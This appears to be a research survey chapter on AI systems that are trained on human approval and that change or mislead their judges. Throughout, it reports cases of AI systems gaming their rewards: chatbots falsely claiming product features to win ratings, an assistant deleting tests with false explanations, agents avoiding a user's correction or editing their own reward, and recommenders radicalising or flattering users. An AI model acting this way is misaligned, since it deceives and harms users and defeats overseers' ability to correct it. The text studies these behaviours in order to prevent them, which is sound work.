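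The trouble is that the two nodes affect each other. A user who has seen ten good explanations for ten deleted tests may reasonably worry less about the eleventh, so accurate beliefs have changed a standard. A user who no longer cares about tests will stop checking whether the explanations are true, so a standard has changed later beliefs. Drawn over several steps, the diagram contains the path

action → beliefs about this repair → later standards → later rating.

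Cutting the arrow from the AI system's action to the judge's views would block honest persuasion along with manipulation, because the arrow looks the same whether the judge is learning something or being misled. A modeller could use separate nodes for good and bad reasons to change one's mind, but would first have to decide which reasons are good.

The diagrams also clarify what the earlier methods do. Myopic training leaves the arrow from action to judge in place but stops counting later ratings as part of the action's utility. Decoupled approval makes the query the decision that training adjusts. As long as reading the query doesn't affect the judge, no path runs from the query through the judge to the rating. Under both methods, the action taken can still change the judge, as it did when flattery made users want more of it.

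A developer could also use each batch of ratings only to train a new model from scratch. The old model's influence on its users would then affect the new model's reward but not the old model's, so the old model would have no incentive to change them. However, the new model would still be trained on ratings from users the old model had changed, and a system trained this way could not learn from a person's replies as they work together.

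### The same system in two diagrams

The result of the test depends on which part of a system the modeller draws as the agent. Carey gives an example, credited to Paul Christiano, of a Q-learning agent whose action changes the next state of the world, which then affects its reward. When the system is drawn this way, a path runs from the action through the next state to the reward, so the diagram admits an incentive to control that state.

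But the program contains a part that only looks up the estimated reward of each action and picks the action with the highest. If the modeller draws that part as the agent, its utility is the estimate, which depends only on the current state and the action. The next state is then no longer on the path from action to utility, so it becomes a side effect. The program, its behaviour and any harm are the same in both diagrams. Carey accepts that the influence may still be finely tuned to the agent's objective, and regards this sensitivity to the modeller's choices as an open problem.

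A chatbot trained on a reward model is in much the same position. Its reward is a predicted rating, so a diagram of its training might go from the reply to the prediction with no person in between. The test would then find no incentive to change the judge. But if the reward model was trained on ratings people gave after the replies had influenced them, its predictions include that influence. A model fitted to Ana's real clicks would predict 9 for provocative posts and 5 for plain ones. A recommender trained on those predictions would agitate her just as surely as one trained on the clicks.

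Carey and colleagues attach a similar warning to their own proposal to reward a recommender for the clicks predicted from a user's original opinions. The predictions must not include the effect of changed opinions. They suggest that the predictions could, for example, be learned from people who have each seen only one post. They add that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little if another variable can act as a proxy for it.

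A more ordinary error is to leave out an arrow. If a developer assumes that an assistant's tone has no lasting effect on its users, the diagram will lack the arrow that matters, and the test will wrongly find no incentive to change the judge. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) notes that causal assumptions are often impossible to test with the data at hand, so the developer may not be able to catch the mistake. Adding every conceivable arrow is safer, but then the test finds a path almost everywhere.

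Carey replies that experts sometimes know which variables affect which without knowing how strongly, and that the test is ideal for such cases. This fits half the diagram, since developers know what their training rewards because they designed it. But they know much less about how months of conversation affect the people who supply the ratings, and the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues found only a limited change.

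### Trained systems, later decisions and intent

The definition concerns optimal policies, and training may not find one. Williams and colleagues saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour when they tried longer conversations, although a longer conversation gives a model more opportunities to change its user. A partly trained system may also influence its judge without gaining anything from it. Carey and colleagues defend the analysis on the grounds that it requires no knowledge of how an agent works inside, only the assumption that the agent is capable enough to do what serves its goal. On that view, the predictions should become more accurate as systems become more capable.

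The proof also covers only one decision, whereas an assistant makes thousands, and whether an incentive exists at one decision can depend on the policy at the others. Carey illustrates this with a lock that opens when both digits are 9. An agent that sets the first digit to 9 has an incentive to control the second, but an agent that sets the first to 8 does not, because the lock will stay shut whatever the second digit is.

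Whether a system gains from changing a judge can also depend on its later decisions. Converting Bob raises the system's utility only if it later shows him conspiracy content, and persuading a user that tests are worthless helps the assistant only if it later skips some. Carey therefore distinguishes incentives that exist under every policy, or every optimal policy, for the other decisions from those that exist under at least one. The path test can still rule out all of these incentives. If the other decisions are treated as chance nodes and no path runs from the remaining decision through the judge to a utility node, there is no incentive to change the judge at that decision.

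A developer might also ask whether a system that changed its judge intended to. Carey builds on definitions of intent by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner and by Ward and others, who have also proposed a related definition of manipulation. Roughly, an agent intends an effect if a worse option would have been at least as good as the one it chose, had the effect been guaranteed either way. Plain posts earn the recommender 5 clicks from Ana, but they would earn 10 if she were going to be agitated anyway, which is more than the 9 from provocative posts. By this definition, the recommender chose provocative posts in order to agitate her. For Ben, plain posts would earn 2 clicks if he were going to be agitated anyway, compared with 7 from provocative posts, so the recommender did not intend to agitate him.

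Intent and the instrumental control incentive have the same path test, but they can differ in practice because intent depends on the agent's model of the world. A recommender that wrongly predicts Ben will click more when he is agitated could agitate him on purpose without gaining anything. Detecting that intent would require evidence of what the system expected, which neither the diagram nor the ratings contain.

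## Judging by an earlier, later, hypothetical or outside view

Instead of training a system on the approval of a person it has just influenced, a developer could use the opinions that person held before using the system, or the opinions they would hold if they had never used it. The developer could also wait until the person has seen the results, or ask someone else. In the notation used for Bob, the developer is choosing which cognitive state, θ, supplies the rating for each action.

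### Opinions from before the system

Developers who use a reward model often collect the ratings first, fit the model, and then leave it unchanged while they train the system. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this can amount to maximising

Σ R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}; θ_start),

where θ_start is the person's cognitive state when they gave the ratings. An action in the tenth week gets the score the person would have given it in the first. Changing the person's mind cannot change that score, so the system gains nothing by doing it for its own sake. If Bob starts in his natural state, every showing of conspiracy content costs the system 100 points, and his later enthusiasm never makes up the loss.

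However, the frozen model protects whatever preferences Bob had when the developer asked him. Suppose another recommender had already turned him into a conspiracy theorist by then. The model scores every showing at +100, so the best policy over ten steps is to show him the content all ten times, for 1,000 points. If Bob recovers after the third step, perhaps because a friend talks to him, he would rate the content at −100. But the frozen model still scores it at +100, so the system shows it to him again and converts him back. Holding a person to earlier preferences after they change their mind is called *lock-in*.

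In a less extreme example from Carroll and colleagues, a therapy chatbot learns the preferences of a user, Charlie, while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns even if Charlie would have come to question them.

A developer could update the reward model whenever the person's opinions change, but a system that plans ahead might then gain reward by steering the updates. Everitt and colleagues analyse a rule meant to prevent this, *current-reward-function optimisation*, which they trace to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Let Θ_t be the reward function in force at time t. At step k, an ordinary agent plans to maximise Σ R(S_t; Θ_t), which scores each future state by the reward function that will be in force by then. Under the new rule it maximises

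Σ R(S_t; Θ_k),

which scores all future states by today's reward function.

Whether such an agent accepts updates depends on how it predicts its own later behaviour. Everitt and colleagues describe a grid world where the agent should collect diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects the mistake if the agent passes by, and the agent can also change the reward function directly by stepping on certain tiles. An ordinary agent sets the tiles to reward both objects and collects both. An agent that uses its current reward function, but predicts that a correction would make it stop collecting rocks, avoids the user. An agent that plans as if it will always pursue its current goal has no reason to avoid the user or touch the tiles, so it gets corrected and collects diamonds.

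Under the last design, Bob's recovery would count, so the system would stop showing him the content. But a conversion would also count, whatever caused it, as it does when decoupled training uses his current ratings.

The analysis also assumes that the reward function has no direct effect on the rest of the world. That is reasonable for a number in a computer's memory, but a person's opinions affect how they act. A system may therefore change someone's opinions to get something done, or as a side effect of doing it.

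### Derek the poet

Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show how serving a person's initial preferences can change those preferences. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike the life and rate each further step of it at −10.

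Suppose Derek initially rates each step as a poet at +10, a number invented here to complete the example. Over ten steps, an assistant that uses his initial ratings earns 100 points by making him a poet and keeping him one. By his ratings at the time of each step, the total is 10 − 9 × 10 = −80, because he rates the first step at +10 and the other nine at −10. The assistant would do the same however low those nine ratings were, because it uses only his initial ratings.

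If the view used to judge the assistant is held fixed, the assistant gets no reward for changing Derek's opinion of poetry. It still gets a reward for making him a poet, and becoming a poet changes his opinion.

Carroll and colleagues think it undesirable to make someone constantly unhappy for a goal they no longer have. One could reply that Derek knew the life might make him unhappy and wanted it anyway. But the frozen model would give the same instructions if Derek had wrongly expected to love being a poet.

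### Opinions the person would have held

Judging by a person's earlier opinions ignores all later changes in them, including those the system didn't cause. An alternative is to use the opinions the person would have developed without the system's influence. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a reward written on a note in an envelope. If an agent's goal is to maximise the reward that was in the envelope an hour ago, it can't change its goal. If the goal is to maximise the reward that will be there in an hour, the agent can write its own. If the goal is to maximise the reward that would have been there in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, the agent can't change its goal by writing a new note.

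They define two properties that a process for learning a reward function might have. Let h be the complete history of what the agent did and observed, and let μ stand for a possible environment, such as a world in which the user likes frank criticism. A learning process gives each reward function R a probability, P(R | h), based on the history. The process is *uninfluenceable* if there are fixed probabilities P(R | μ) for which

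P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h),

where the sum runs over the environments. In other words, facts about the environment settle which reward function is right, and the agent's actions can only help it to discover those facts.

The weaker property concerns averages. Let E[R | h] be the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after history h. The process is *unriggable* if

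Σ P(h | π) · E[R | h]

is the same for every policy π, both at the start and from any point the agent may have reached. The agent then can't push the result in a chosen direction on average. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, because Σ P(h | π) · P(μ | h) = P(μ): whatever an agent does to gather evidence, its average belief about the environment afterwards equals its belief beforehand.

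For example, a child chooses between banking and medicine by asking one parent and treating the answer as final. Banking is easier, so the child earns 10 points if banking turns out to be the right career and 1 point if medicine does.

| What the child expects | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on what | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
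| The parents' answers are independent | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

When the parents' answers are independent, they may disagree. The child's career then depends on which parent the child asks, and no fact about the world settles it. The process is therefore influenceable, although the child can't use it to make banking more likely.

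Influence of this kind can still do harm. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and its goal is to win. Before the toss, it can flip a switch that changes its goal to losing. Whether or not it flips the switch, there is a one-half chance that its goal will be a victory for White, so the process is unriggable. But losing is easier than winning, so the agent flips the switch.

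A riggable process can make an agent give up reward under every goal it might have. Suppose asking the mother loses the child one point whichever career is right. A child who expects her to say "banker" will still ask her, because 10 − 1 = 9 points is more than the 1 point available after asking the father.

Training on Bob's current ratings is riggable in the same way. Bob's answers depend on whether the system has influenced him, and the system can choose whether to influence him before it asks.

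### Making a learning process uninfluenceable

Armstrong and colleagues show how to turn any learning process into an uninfluenceable one. The designer picks a default policy, π₀, and defines the right reward function as the one the process would have learned had the agent followed that policy:

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π₀, μ) · P(R | h).

The policy π₀ is fixed, so the agent's actual behavior can't change the result. If π₀ leaves Bob alone, natural Bob is the judge, and influenced Bob's praise for conspiracy content doesn't count.

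They tested this in a small grid world version of the career example, in which the agent asked a parent by walking to them and each step lost the agent 0.1 points. The default policy was to ask the mother, so her answer defined the right career. When both parents would have said "doctor", the ordinary agent avoided asking either. Because it was still uncertain, it could count half of the banker's reward, so it took the money and appeared to earn 4.9 points, but it earned −0.1 by the mother's standard. The counterfactual agent already knew what she would have said, went straight for the stethoscope and earned 0.9. When the parents' answers were independent, the ordinary agent asked the father because he was nearer. It appeared to earn 5.2 points on average but earned 2.45 by the mother's standard, against 5.0 for the counterfactual agent.

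The agent that avoids asking is like an assistant that never checks whether its user still wants something. Both can keep a convenient goal without falsifying an answer or changing anyone's mind.

### Predicting an opinion nobody gave

Counterfactual learning requires the system to predict ratings that nobody will give. In the grid world, the agent knew what the mother would say, but a chatbot would have to estimate what a user would think today if they had not spent the past year talking to it.

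Everitt and colleagues argue that an agent can learn to make such estimates if people form opinions by mechanisms that work the same way with and without the agent's influence. They also consider having the agent infer the user's real preferences from the ratings it receives. The designer must then specify how users' ratings depend on their preferences, including when the users have been manipulated. The agent can't learn that relationship from data, because nobody observes the preferences. Both approaches can take a lot of computing power.

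Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe a case where a system can learn from the counterfactual directly. Their *counterfactual oracle* is the question-answering system mentioned earlier, which earns reward only when nobody reads its answer. Let F be the quantity it has to forecast, o its answer, and I a variable that is 1 if the answer goes unread and 0 otherwise. Its reward can be

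−I · (F − o)².

Its best answer is the average value that F would have if nobody read the forecast.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. Suppose a company would make 6 if nobody read the forecast. Publishing a forecast of 6 raises its profit to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, but a published forecast of 10.5 would come true, since 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. A system rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts could therefore get the maximum reward by forecasting 10.5. The counterfactual oracle instead learned to forecast what profits would be if nobody read its answer, and its forecasts were still wrong when people read them.

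To apply this to approval, a developer could withhold the system from some randomly chosen people and use their opinions to train predictions of what unaffected users would think. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that if people don't read one oracle's answer and then ask a second oracle the same question, the first has to forecast a world that the second has influenced. Likewise, people who can't use one company's chatbot may use a competitor's, which could influence their opinions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an oracle whose answers go unread only in the model it uses for planning. This avoids withholding real answers, but the forecasts then depend on how well the model represents a world where nobody reads the answers.

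### What the unaffected judge misses

Even a perfect prediction of what a user would think without the AI's influence can be a poor guide. Everitt and colleagues point out that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real correction because the user would not have made it under the default policy. For example, a user might learn from a coding assistant why a certain shortcut is dangerous and ask it to stop taking that shortcut. The user would never have learned this without the assistant, so a counterfactual agent would give the request no weight.

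Carroll and colleagues describe the same drawback with an example that is structured like Bob's but has a happier outcome. An AI personal trainer can nudge Diana, who is tired, until she has more energy and welcomes the nudging. Left alone, she would stay tired and want no nudges, so a trainer that goes by the opinions she would have held without it never nudges her. It forgoes every improvement that she would have come to appreciate through its influence.

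The unaffected judge also hasn't lived with the consequences. The reader who became cynical because of clickbait would have stayed trusting without it. That trusting reader would rate a clickbait article 3 and a good article 2. Ten clickbait articles would then total 30 and ten good ones 20, so a recommender using these ratings shows only clickbait. It ignores the real reader's complaints because it caused them.

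Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal in advance. Even in the career example, someone would have to define what counts as a parent and what counts as asking.

### Opinions after seeing the results

The case of the disappointed reader is a reason to ask people for their judgment later, when they know how things turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training method based on this idea, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. The paper argues that people who rate advice immediately have to guess its consequences, and an AI system can raise its ratings by making them guess too optimistically.

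In the main RLHS experiment, a simulated customer needed a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot could see the features of three products, but the customer could learn them only by asking. The customer then bought one of the products or none. In ordinary training, a judge compared two such conversations and picked the better one right after the customer's decision. In RLHS, the judge picked only after a model had simulated the outcome, such as the customer discovering that the television lacked 8K. Llama-3.1-70B, a large language model, played the customer and the judge and simulated the outcomes. Training used 10,000 comparisons per task.

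Liang and colleagues measured how well the purchases served the customers. A product without the required feature scored −1 and no purchase scored 0. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option. The table shows results for the small model Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

| When the judge chose | Customer satisfaction | Actual benefit |
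|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the large model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Chatbots trained on immediate judgements learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Customers were delighted and bought the wrong things.

The researchers then had 200 people shop with versions of another small model, Llama-3-8B. Immediate ratings on a five-point scale were almost the same after ordinary training (3.74) and hindsight training (3.69). Once buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, the average rating fell to 2.65 for the ordinary version but was 3.71 for the hindsight version. The ordinary version had a regret rate of 64% and an actual benefit of −0.16, compared with 23% and 0.43 for the hindsight version. These differences are large, though the shop was artificial.

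The method works even with an imperfect simulator because the simulator isn't given the chatbot's sales talk. It may wrongly predict that a television will disappoint, but the chatbot can't cause or prevent that error by describing the television differently. Developers still need to keep the simulator reasonably accurate, and training it on preferences may reduce its accuracy. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) reports that training such a simulator further on comparisons from a truthful judge moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never happened. That experiment did not involve RLHS, but it is a reason to be careful when the simulator and the chatbot are the same model.

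### Why hindsight doesn't restore a changed judge

Hindsight corrects beliefs about what happened, but it leaves the person's standards as they are. Liang and colleagues' definitions make this explicit. Let U(s; θ) be the value of situation s to a person with preferences θ. An immediate judge estimates

E[U(s; θ)] with s drawn from the judge's own beliefs,

while hindsight replaces this with

E[U(s; θ)] with s drawn from the simulator.

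The preferences θ are the same in both expressions. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from stopping the simulation early shrinks exponentially as the judge sees more of the consequences, but their proof assumes that preferences stay fixed. Their human experiment also largely fixed preferences by assigning participants their requirements, so the chatbot had little opportunity to change what they wanted.

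If the booking assistant studied by Williams and colleagues falsely claims to have booked a flight, the user finds out at the airport, and a later rating reflects the lie. But if it has persuaded the user not to want the trip, the user stays at home and discovers nothing wrong, so a later rating doesn't reflect the persuasion. The shopping study had a similar gap because people who bought nothing received no further information before their second rating.

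For Bob, hindsight is worse than an immediate rating. Carroll and colleagues consider a system that scores every action by the person's final opinion. Once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, he approves of everything that made him one, including the first showing. Ten showings therefore earn 10 × 100 = 1,000 points, compared with 800 when Bob rates each showing by the standards he held just before it. Under this scoring, even a system that plans only one step ahead scores higher by converting him.

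Carroll and colleagues work out the best policy for each choice of judge in their examples:

| Whose opinion counts | Bob, starting in his natural state | Derek | The clickbait reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person at the start | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Show clickbait |
| The person without the system | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Show clickbait |
| The person at the end | Convert him | Make him a poet, then stop at the last step | Show good articles |

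Relying on the person's later view works best in the clickbait case, where the person has learned from a bad experience, and worst in Bob's, where the experience changed his standards. Derek's case shows that a system that knows when the final rating will happen can also choose which version of him gives it. As a poet, Derek would look back on his life with dislike, but if the assistant stops encouraging him just before the end, he becomes ambitious again and is glad to have been a poet.

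Real conversations may contain both kinds of case. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude users who had acted against their own values gave low ratings, but those who had adopted false beliefs did not. Waiting before asking for ratings would help a developer hear from the first group. It would help with the second only if something corrected their beliefs before they gave the rating.

### Someone else's opinion

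People who have never used the system can judge Bob's recommendations without having gone through his conversion. Most would reject the conspiracy content whichever state he started in, and they would probably object to encouraging a pharmacist to sell her employer's medicine. Outsiders can therefore catch cases that someone relying on the user's own earlier, later or hypothetical opinions would miss.

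Outsiders often don't know the facts that make an action right for a particular person. If a coding assistant deletes a test while fixing code, an outside programmer may give the fix a lower rating because they don't know, as the user does, that the team dropped the tested feature last year. The developer could show the outsider the whole conversation, but that would include the assistant's explanation for deleting the test. If the explanation is false, the outsider may believe it just as the user did.

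Outsiders also have their own tastes. The gap between the two ratings is

user's rating − outsider's rating = induced approval + other differences between the two people,

and the ratings alone don't show how large each part is. A user who has always liked blunt criticism may rate a harsh reply much higher than an outsider would, with no influence from the system at all.

In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) tested how consistently outsiders judge other people's conversations. They asked 124 crowd workers to rate 200 conversations about films on 18 qualities, from the point of view of the person seeking a recommendation. They measured reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how much of the variation in ratings reflects differences between conversations rather than between raters. For satisfaction,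 reliability was 0.30 for a single rater and 0.69 for the average of about five raters. For rapport, even the average reached only 0.47. Many of the ratings also rose and fell together, as if each worker had formed one general impression and applied it to most of the questions.

Averaging cancels out individual raters' strictness or generosity, but it can't add a fact about the user that none of them know. The study also measured only whether outsiders agreed with one another, not whether they agreed with the people in the conversations, and all the conversations were between humans.

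Agreement between outsiders can be misleading. In *User Review Writing via Interview with Dialogue Systems* (2026), an AI system interviewed people, wrote reviews for them and predicted the ratings they would give. Its predictions were closer to outside readers' ratings than to the users' own. A developer who checked an AI judge against outside raters might therefore find good agreement even though both had misjudged what the user thought.

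Outsiders can also share the weakness the developer hopes to correct. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compared ordinary raters with trained experts on replies meant to give emotional support. When both experts found that a reply endorsed what the user had said, a majority of the ordinary raters noticed it only 60% of the time. Friend-style replies contained more endorsement than therapist-style replies, but the raters found the two about equally helpful. They did not need long exposure to a flattering system to overlook the difference. Replacing users with outsiders like these would therefore remove the effects of such exposure but leave much of the ordinary appeal of flattery.

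AI judges are cheaper than human ones, and a judge that starts afresh with each conversation can't become more favorable to a system over several months. But it still has to read what the system writes, and that text can influence it. In the loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, the model in training learned to sway a frozen judge through the tone of its summaries.

An AI judge can also misread evidence of what the user wanted. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a small shopping assistant that learned from its daily work, using an AI judge to decide from simulated users' reactions whether it had succeeded. Some of these users gave up politely instead of complaining. In three of five runs, the judge mistook one to three polite exits on the first night for successes, and the assistant learned from them. Exam scores in those three runs fell to between 0 and 3 and never recovered,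 while the other two runs reached 55 and 57. At least 96% of what the assistant learned in the three failed runs came from unsuccessful attempts. The researchers then counted each lesson only once and waited for five lessons before training, but two of five runs still collapsed.

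## Path-specific objectives: ignoring effects that run through the person

Training a system on approval requires a causal path from its actions, through the person judging them, to the rating, but that path also gives the system an incentive to change the person. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, published by Farquhar and colleagues before MONA, proposes leaving the path in place but excluding it from the reward calculation. Each action is scored as if the person had developed the way they would have without that action. Decoupled approval, frozen preference models and several other proposals are special cases of this approach.

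### Delicate and stable states

Farquhar and colleagues divide the world into a robust part, S, which designers know how to reward, and a *delicate state*, Z. A state is delicate if it is *subtle* (hard to write a reward for) and *manipulable* (easily harmed by deliberate action). The designers of a video recommender may know exactly what its bandwidth should cost, but they would struggle to write down which political beliefs its users should hold.

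A state can be subtle because there is no defensible ranking of the values it can take, or because designers don't trust themselves to describe the right ranking. The law may also forbid rewarding a change to the state, such as moving a market price. Sometimes a reward is unenforceable because changing the state also disables the penalty for changing it. Bob's opinions are an example, because Bob won't penalise the system for influencing him once it has done so.

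Leaving the delicate state out of the reward function doesn't remove the incentive to change it, because a recommender rewarded only for clicks can still get more of them by changing users' opinions.

Removing that incentive makes the system safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning it is unlikely to be harmed when nobody is trying to change it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a manipulable but stable state to a puzzle box. Pressure in the right places opens the box easily, but someone can fumble with it or even use it as a mallet without opening it. They also note that making users type out a command before deleting their files prevents accidents but not sabotage, while a secret password helps against both.

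They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already cope with influences from many directions. This guess is hard to confirm, because no number of good results can prove that a state is stable, while one harmless-looking behaviour with a bad result shows that it is not. Stability is also a matter of degree, since some sequence of actions can harm any manipulable state, and a system might stumble on that sequence by chance.

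### Scoring an action by some of its effects

The method relies on *path-specific effects*, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined in 2001. A path-specific effect is the change in an outcome when a default action, ā, is switched to an alternative, a, along chosen causal paths only. Everywhere else, each variable receives the value it would have had under ā.

Here the excluded paths are all those that lead from the action into the delicate state, including indirect ones. A recommender might change which friends a user talks to, for instance, and the friends might change the user's opinions. With U for total reward and Z_ā for the delicate state under the default, the effect of a is

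E[U_{a, Z_ā}] − E[U_ā].

The second term is the same for every action, so the system can maximise the first. Farquhar and colleagues call this a *path-specific objective*.

If plain posts are the default, Ana, Ben and Cara, the three users in the earlier click table, all count as calm.

| User | Plain posts, user calm | Provocative posts, user counted as calm | Provocative posts, actual clicks | Choice under the path-specific objective |
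|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 9 | Plain |
| Ben | 5 | 7 | 7 | Provocative |
| Cara | 8 | 6 | 4 | Plain |

The recommender changes its choice only for Ana. It now gets credit for just 4 of her 9 clicks on provocative posts, so it shows her plain ones instead. Ben still receives provocative posts, which still agitate him.

When a system makes many decisions, the score of an action also depends on what the system will do later. Farquhar and colleagues fill in the policy that the system currently expects to follow. The score is then

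E[Σ R(S_t, A_t, Z̄_t)],

where the robust state, S_t, responds to the action and Z̄_t is the delicate state as it would have developed under the default. In this altered model, no path runs from the action through the delicate state to the reward, so the graphical test finds no instrumental control incentive. In the real world, the action affects the person as much as before.

### Three ways to fill in the delicate state

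Nobody observes how the person would have developed under the default, so designers have to supply a substitute. Farquhar and colleagues think the most principled way is to choose a trustworthy *default policy* and simulate the person's development under it. This requires a good simulator of the whole system, including the person. Designers without one can use a *rule for the state*, such as assuming that people gradually grow fonder of what they already like. The crudest option is a *fixed state*, which keeps the person's recorded preferences unchanged. This is reasonable over periods when people would not have changed much anyway.

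Whichever substitute the designers choose, it must not depend, even indirectly, on the action being scored. If they use the state that the system's own behaviour will produce, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

Several methods from earlier sections differ mainly in what they fill in:

| Method | State of the judge used to score an action | Kind of substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupled approval | The state after a separate action drawn from the system's own policy | Default policy |
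| Counterfactual reward | The state under a default policy chosen in advance | Default policy |
| Frozen preference model | The state when the developer collected the ratings | Fixed state |
| Current-reward-function optimisation | The state at the moment of decision | Fixed state |
| Context swapping | The state of users whom another learner served | Default policy, approximately |

In decoupled approval, the system takes an action, a, and the judge rates the query, k, in the resulting state. So a serves as the default action, and training scores k by R(k; Z_a). Unusually, this default comes from the system's current policy, which changes during training. Farquhar and colleagues warn that the standard convergence proofs need a default that doesn't depend on the current policy.

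In the example where flattery gave users a taste for flattery, decoupled training favoured flattering answers once the assistant flattered more than 10% of the time. With a fixed default policy that never flatters, flattering answers would score 1 and honest ones 2 throughout training, so there would be no tipping point. The developer would need ratings from users who had only interacted with the default policy, or a model of such users.

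Frozen preference models have no moving default, but they risk lock-in. The later MONA paper by Farquhar and colleagues treats a recommender with a frozen preference model as a case of MONA in which the overseer's forecast supplies the entire reward.

Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, formalised an earlier version for single decisions, based on an idea of the researcher Chris Olah. In this version, one draw from the agent's policy determines the excluded channel, and a second draw determines everything else.

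A comment under Taylor's post describes a drawback. An agent sees a coin toss and then makes either a paperclip or a staple. If the coin landed heads, someone presses a button, and then only paperclips have value. Otherwise, only staples do. The agent should make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails. But the formula draws the button press independently of the coin the agent saw, so the agent always makes whichever product is worth more on average. An assistant built this way might ignore a user who says they are tired and want short answers, because the mood used for scoring is drawn separately. The substitutes that Farquhar and colleagues propose start from the person's current state, which avoids the problem as long as the system can observe that state.

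### The barging example

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short route, and the agent can push them into a river. The person's position is the delicate state.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
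| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | Person falls into the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

A standard agent barges and then takes the short way, for a reward of 10. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person would stay on the path no matter what the agent did. By that calculation, barging and then taking the short way earns nothing, so the agent takes the long way for a reward of 1. To compare the two, the researchers subtracted 11 points for barging, a penalty neither agent knew about. The standard agent's score fell to −1, and the path-specific agent's stayed at 1.

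Here a designer could have written the penalty into the reward instead. The method is for cases where nobody can say what the penalty should be.

The path-specific agent still takes the person's position into account. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, it takes the short way. The researchers tested an agent that acted at random 10% of the time and so occasionally barged by accident. It took the short way after an accident, and it averaged 1.43 points before the penalty and 0.9 after it. An agent that kept to the long way after an accident would have scored lower, since the harm was already done.

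This flexibility is less desirable when the judge is human. Training relies on random variation in behaviour, so an assistant will sometimes flatter its users by accident. If the delicate state is fixed at its current value before each decision, the assistant has no incentive to make users easier to please, but it can still exploit those its earlier flattery has already affected.

### A recommender that still changes its users

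For a larger test, Farquhar and colleagues used Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Recommendations change both users' preferences and their loyalty (how often they visit). Every 10 steps, population-based training replaces the worst recommenders with copies of the best, which rewards a recommender for making its users more predictable.

The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as robust, because they thought a service may fairly earn loyalty by being good. They changed only the score used for selection, and tested three variants of it. The first used users' starting preferences. The second used the preferences that users would have developed after random recommendations. The third used preferences that followed a fixed rule, under which each user's preference for their favourite topic grows slightly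 at every step.

The simulation was run with 100 random seeds, for 2,000 steps each. All three variants slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, though the one that used random recommendations as its default policy slowed it slightly more. As intended, the recommendations in this simulation were about as accurate as before, and loyalty changed as much as before. Training took less than 15% longer.

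But preferences still drifted. Even a recommender that chose at random and never learned caused some drift, because users became more interested in whatever they saw. Accurate recommenders cause more drift, even without an incentive to change users' preferences, because they show people the same topics repeatedly.

This also explains a disappointing result for context swapping, in which learners rotate through separate copies of the environment. It seemed to work at first only because the rotation slowed learning. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, which led to more drift. Context swapping is also flawed as a path-specific objective because learners eventually return to the same users, which weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it. The copies also diverge over time, whereas a proper default would restart from the person's actual state at each decision.

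The researchers measured how far preferences had moved from their starting point, which is not the same as measuring harm. They say they do not know what desirable preferences would look like here, which is what makes the state subtle, so they have no way to check whether the slower drift was better for anyone.

### Changing people without an incentive to

The recommender simulation is unstable by design, but real services could be unstable for similar reasons. Farquhar and colleagues mention that the content a person finds most interesting, given their present outlook, might also radicalise them. A system that only served people's present interests would then radicalise them even though it gained nothing from the change. Removing any incentive to change them would not alter its choices, just as it did not alter what the recommender showed Ben.

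Bob's case shows how long such a side effect can last. Suppose he is already a conspiracy theorist, the default action is to do nothing, and the system uses a path-specific objective. Showing him the content now earns 100 points, and doing nothing earns 0. Doing nothing would also return him to his natural state, but the objective ignores every effect on his state, so his recovery doesn't change the score. The system therefore shows him the content. He is still influenced at the next step, so the system makes the same choice again, and it keeps him a conspiracy theorist indefinitely even though it has no incentive to do so.

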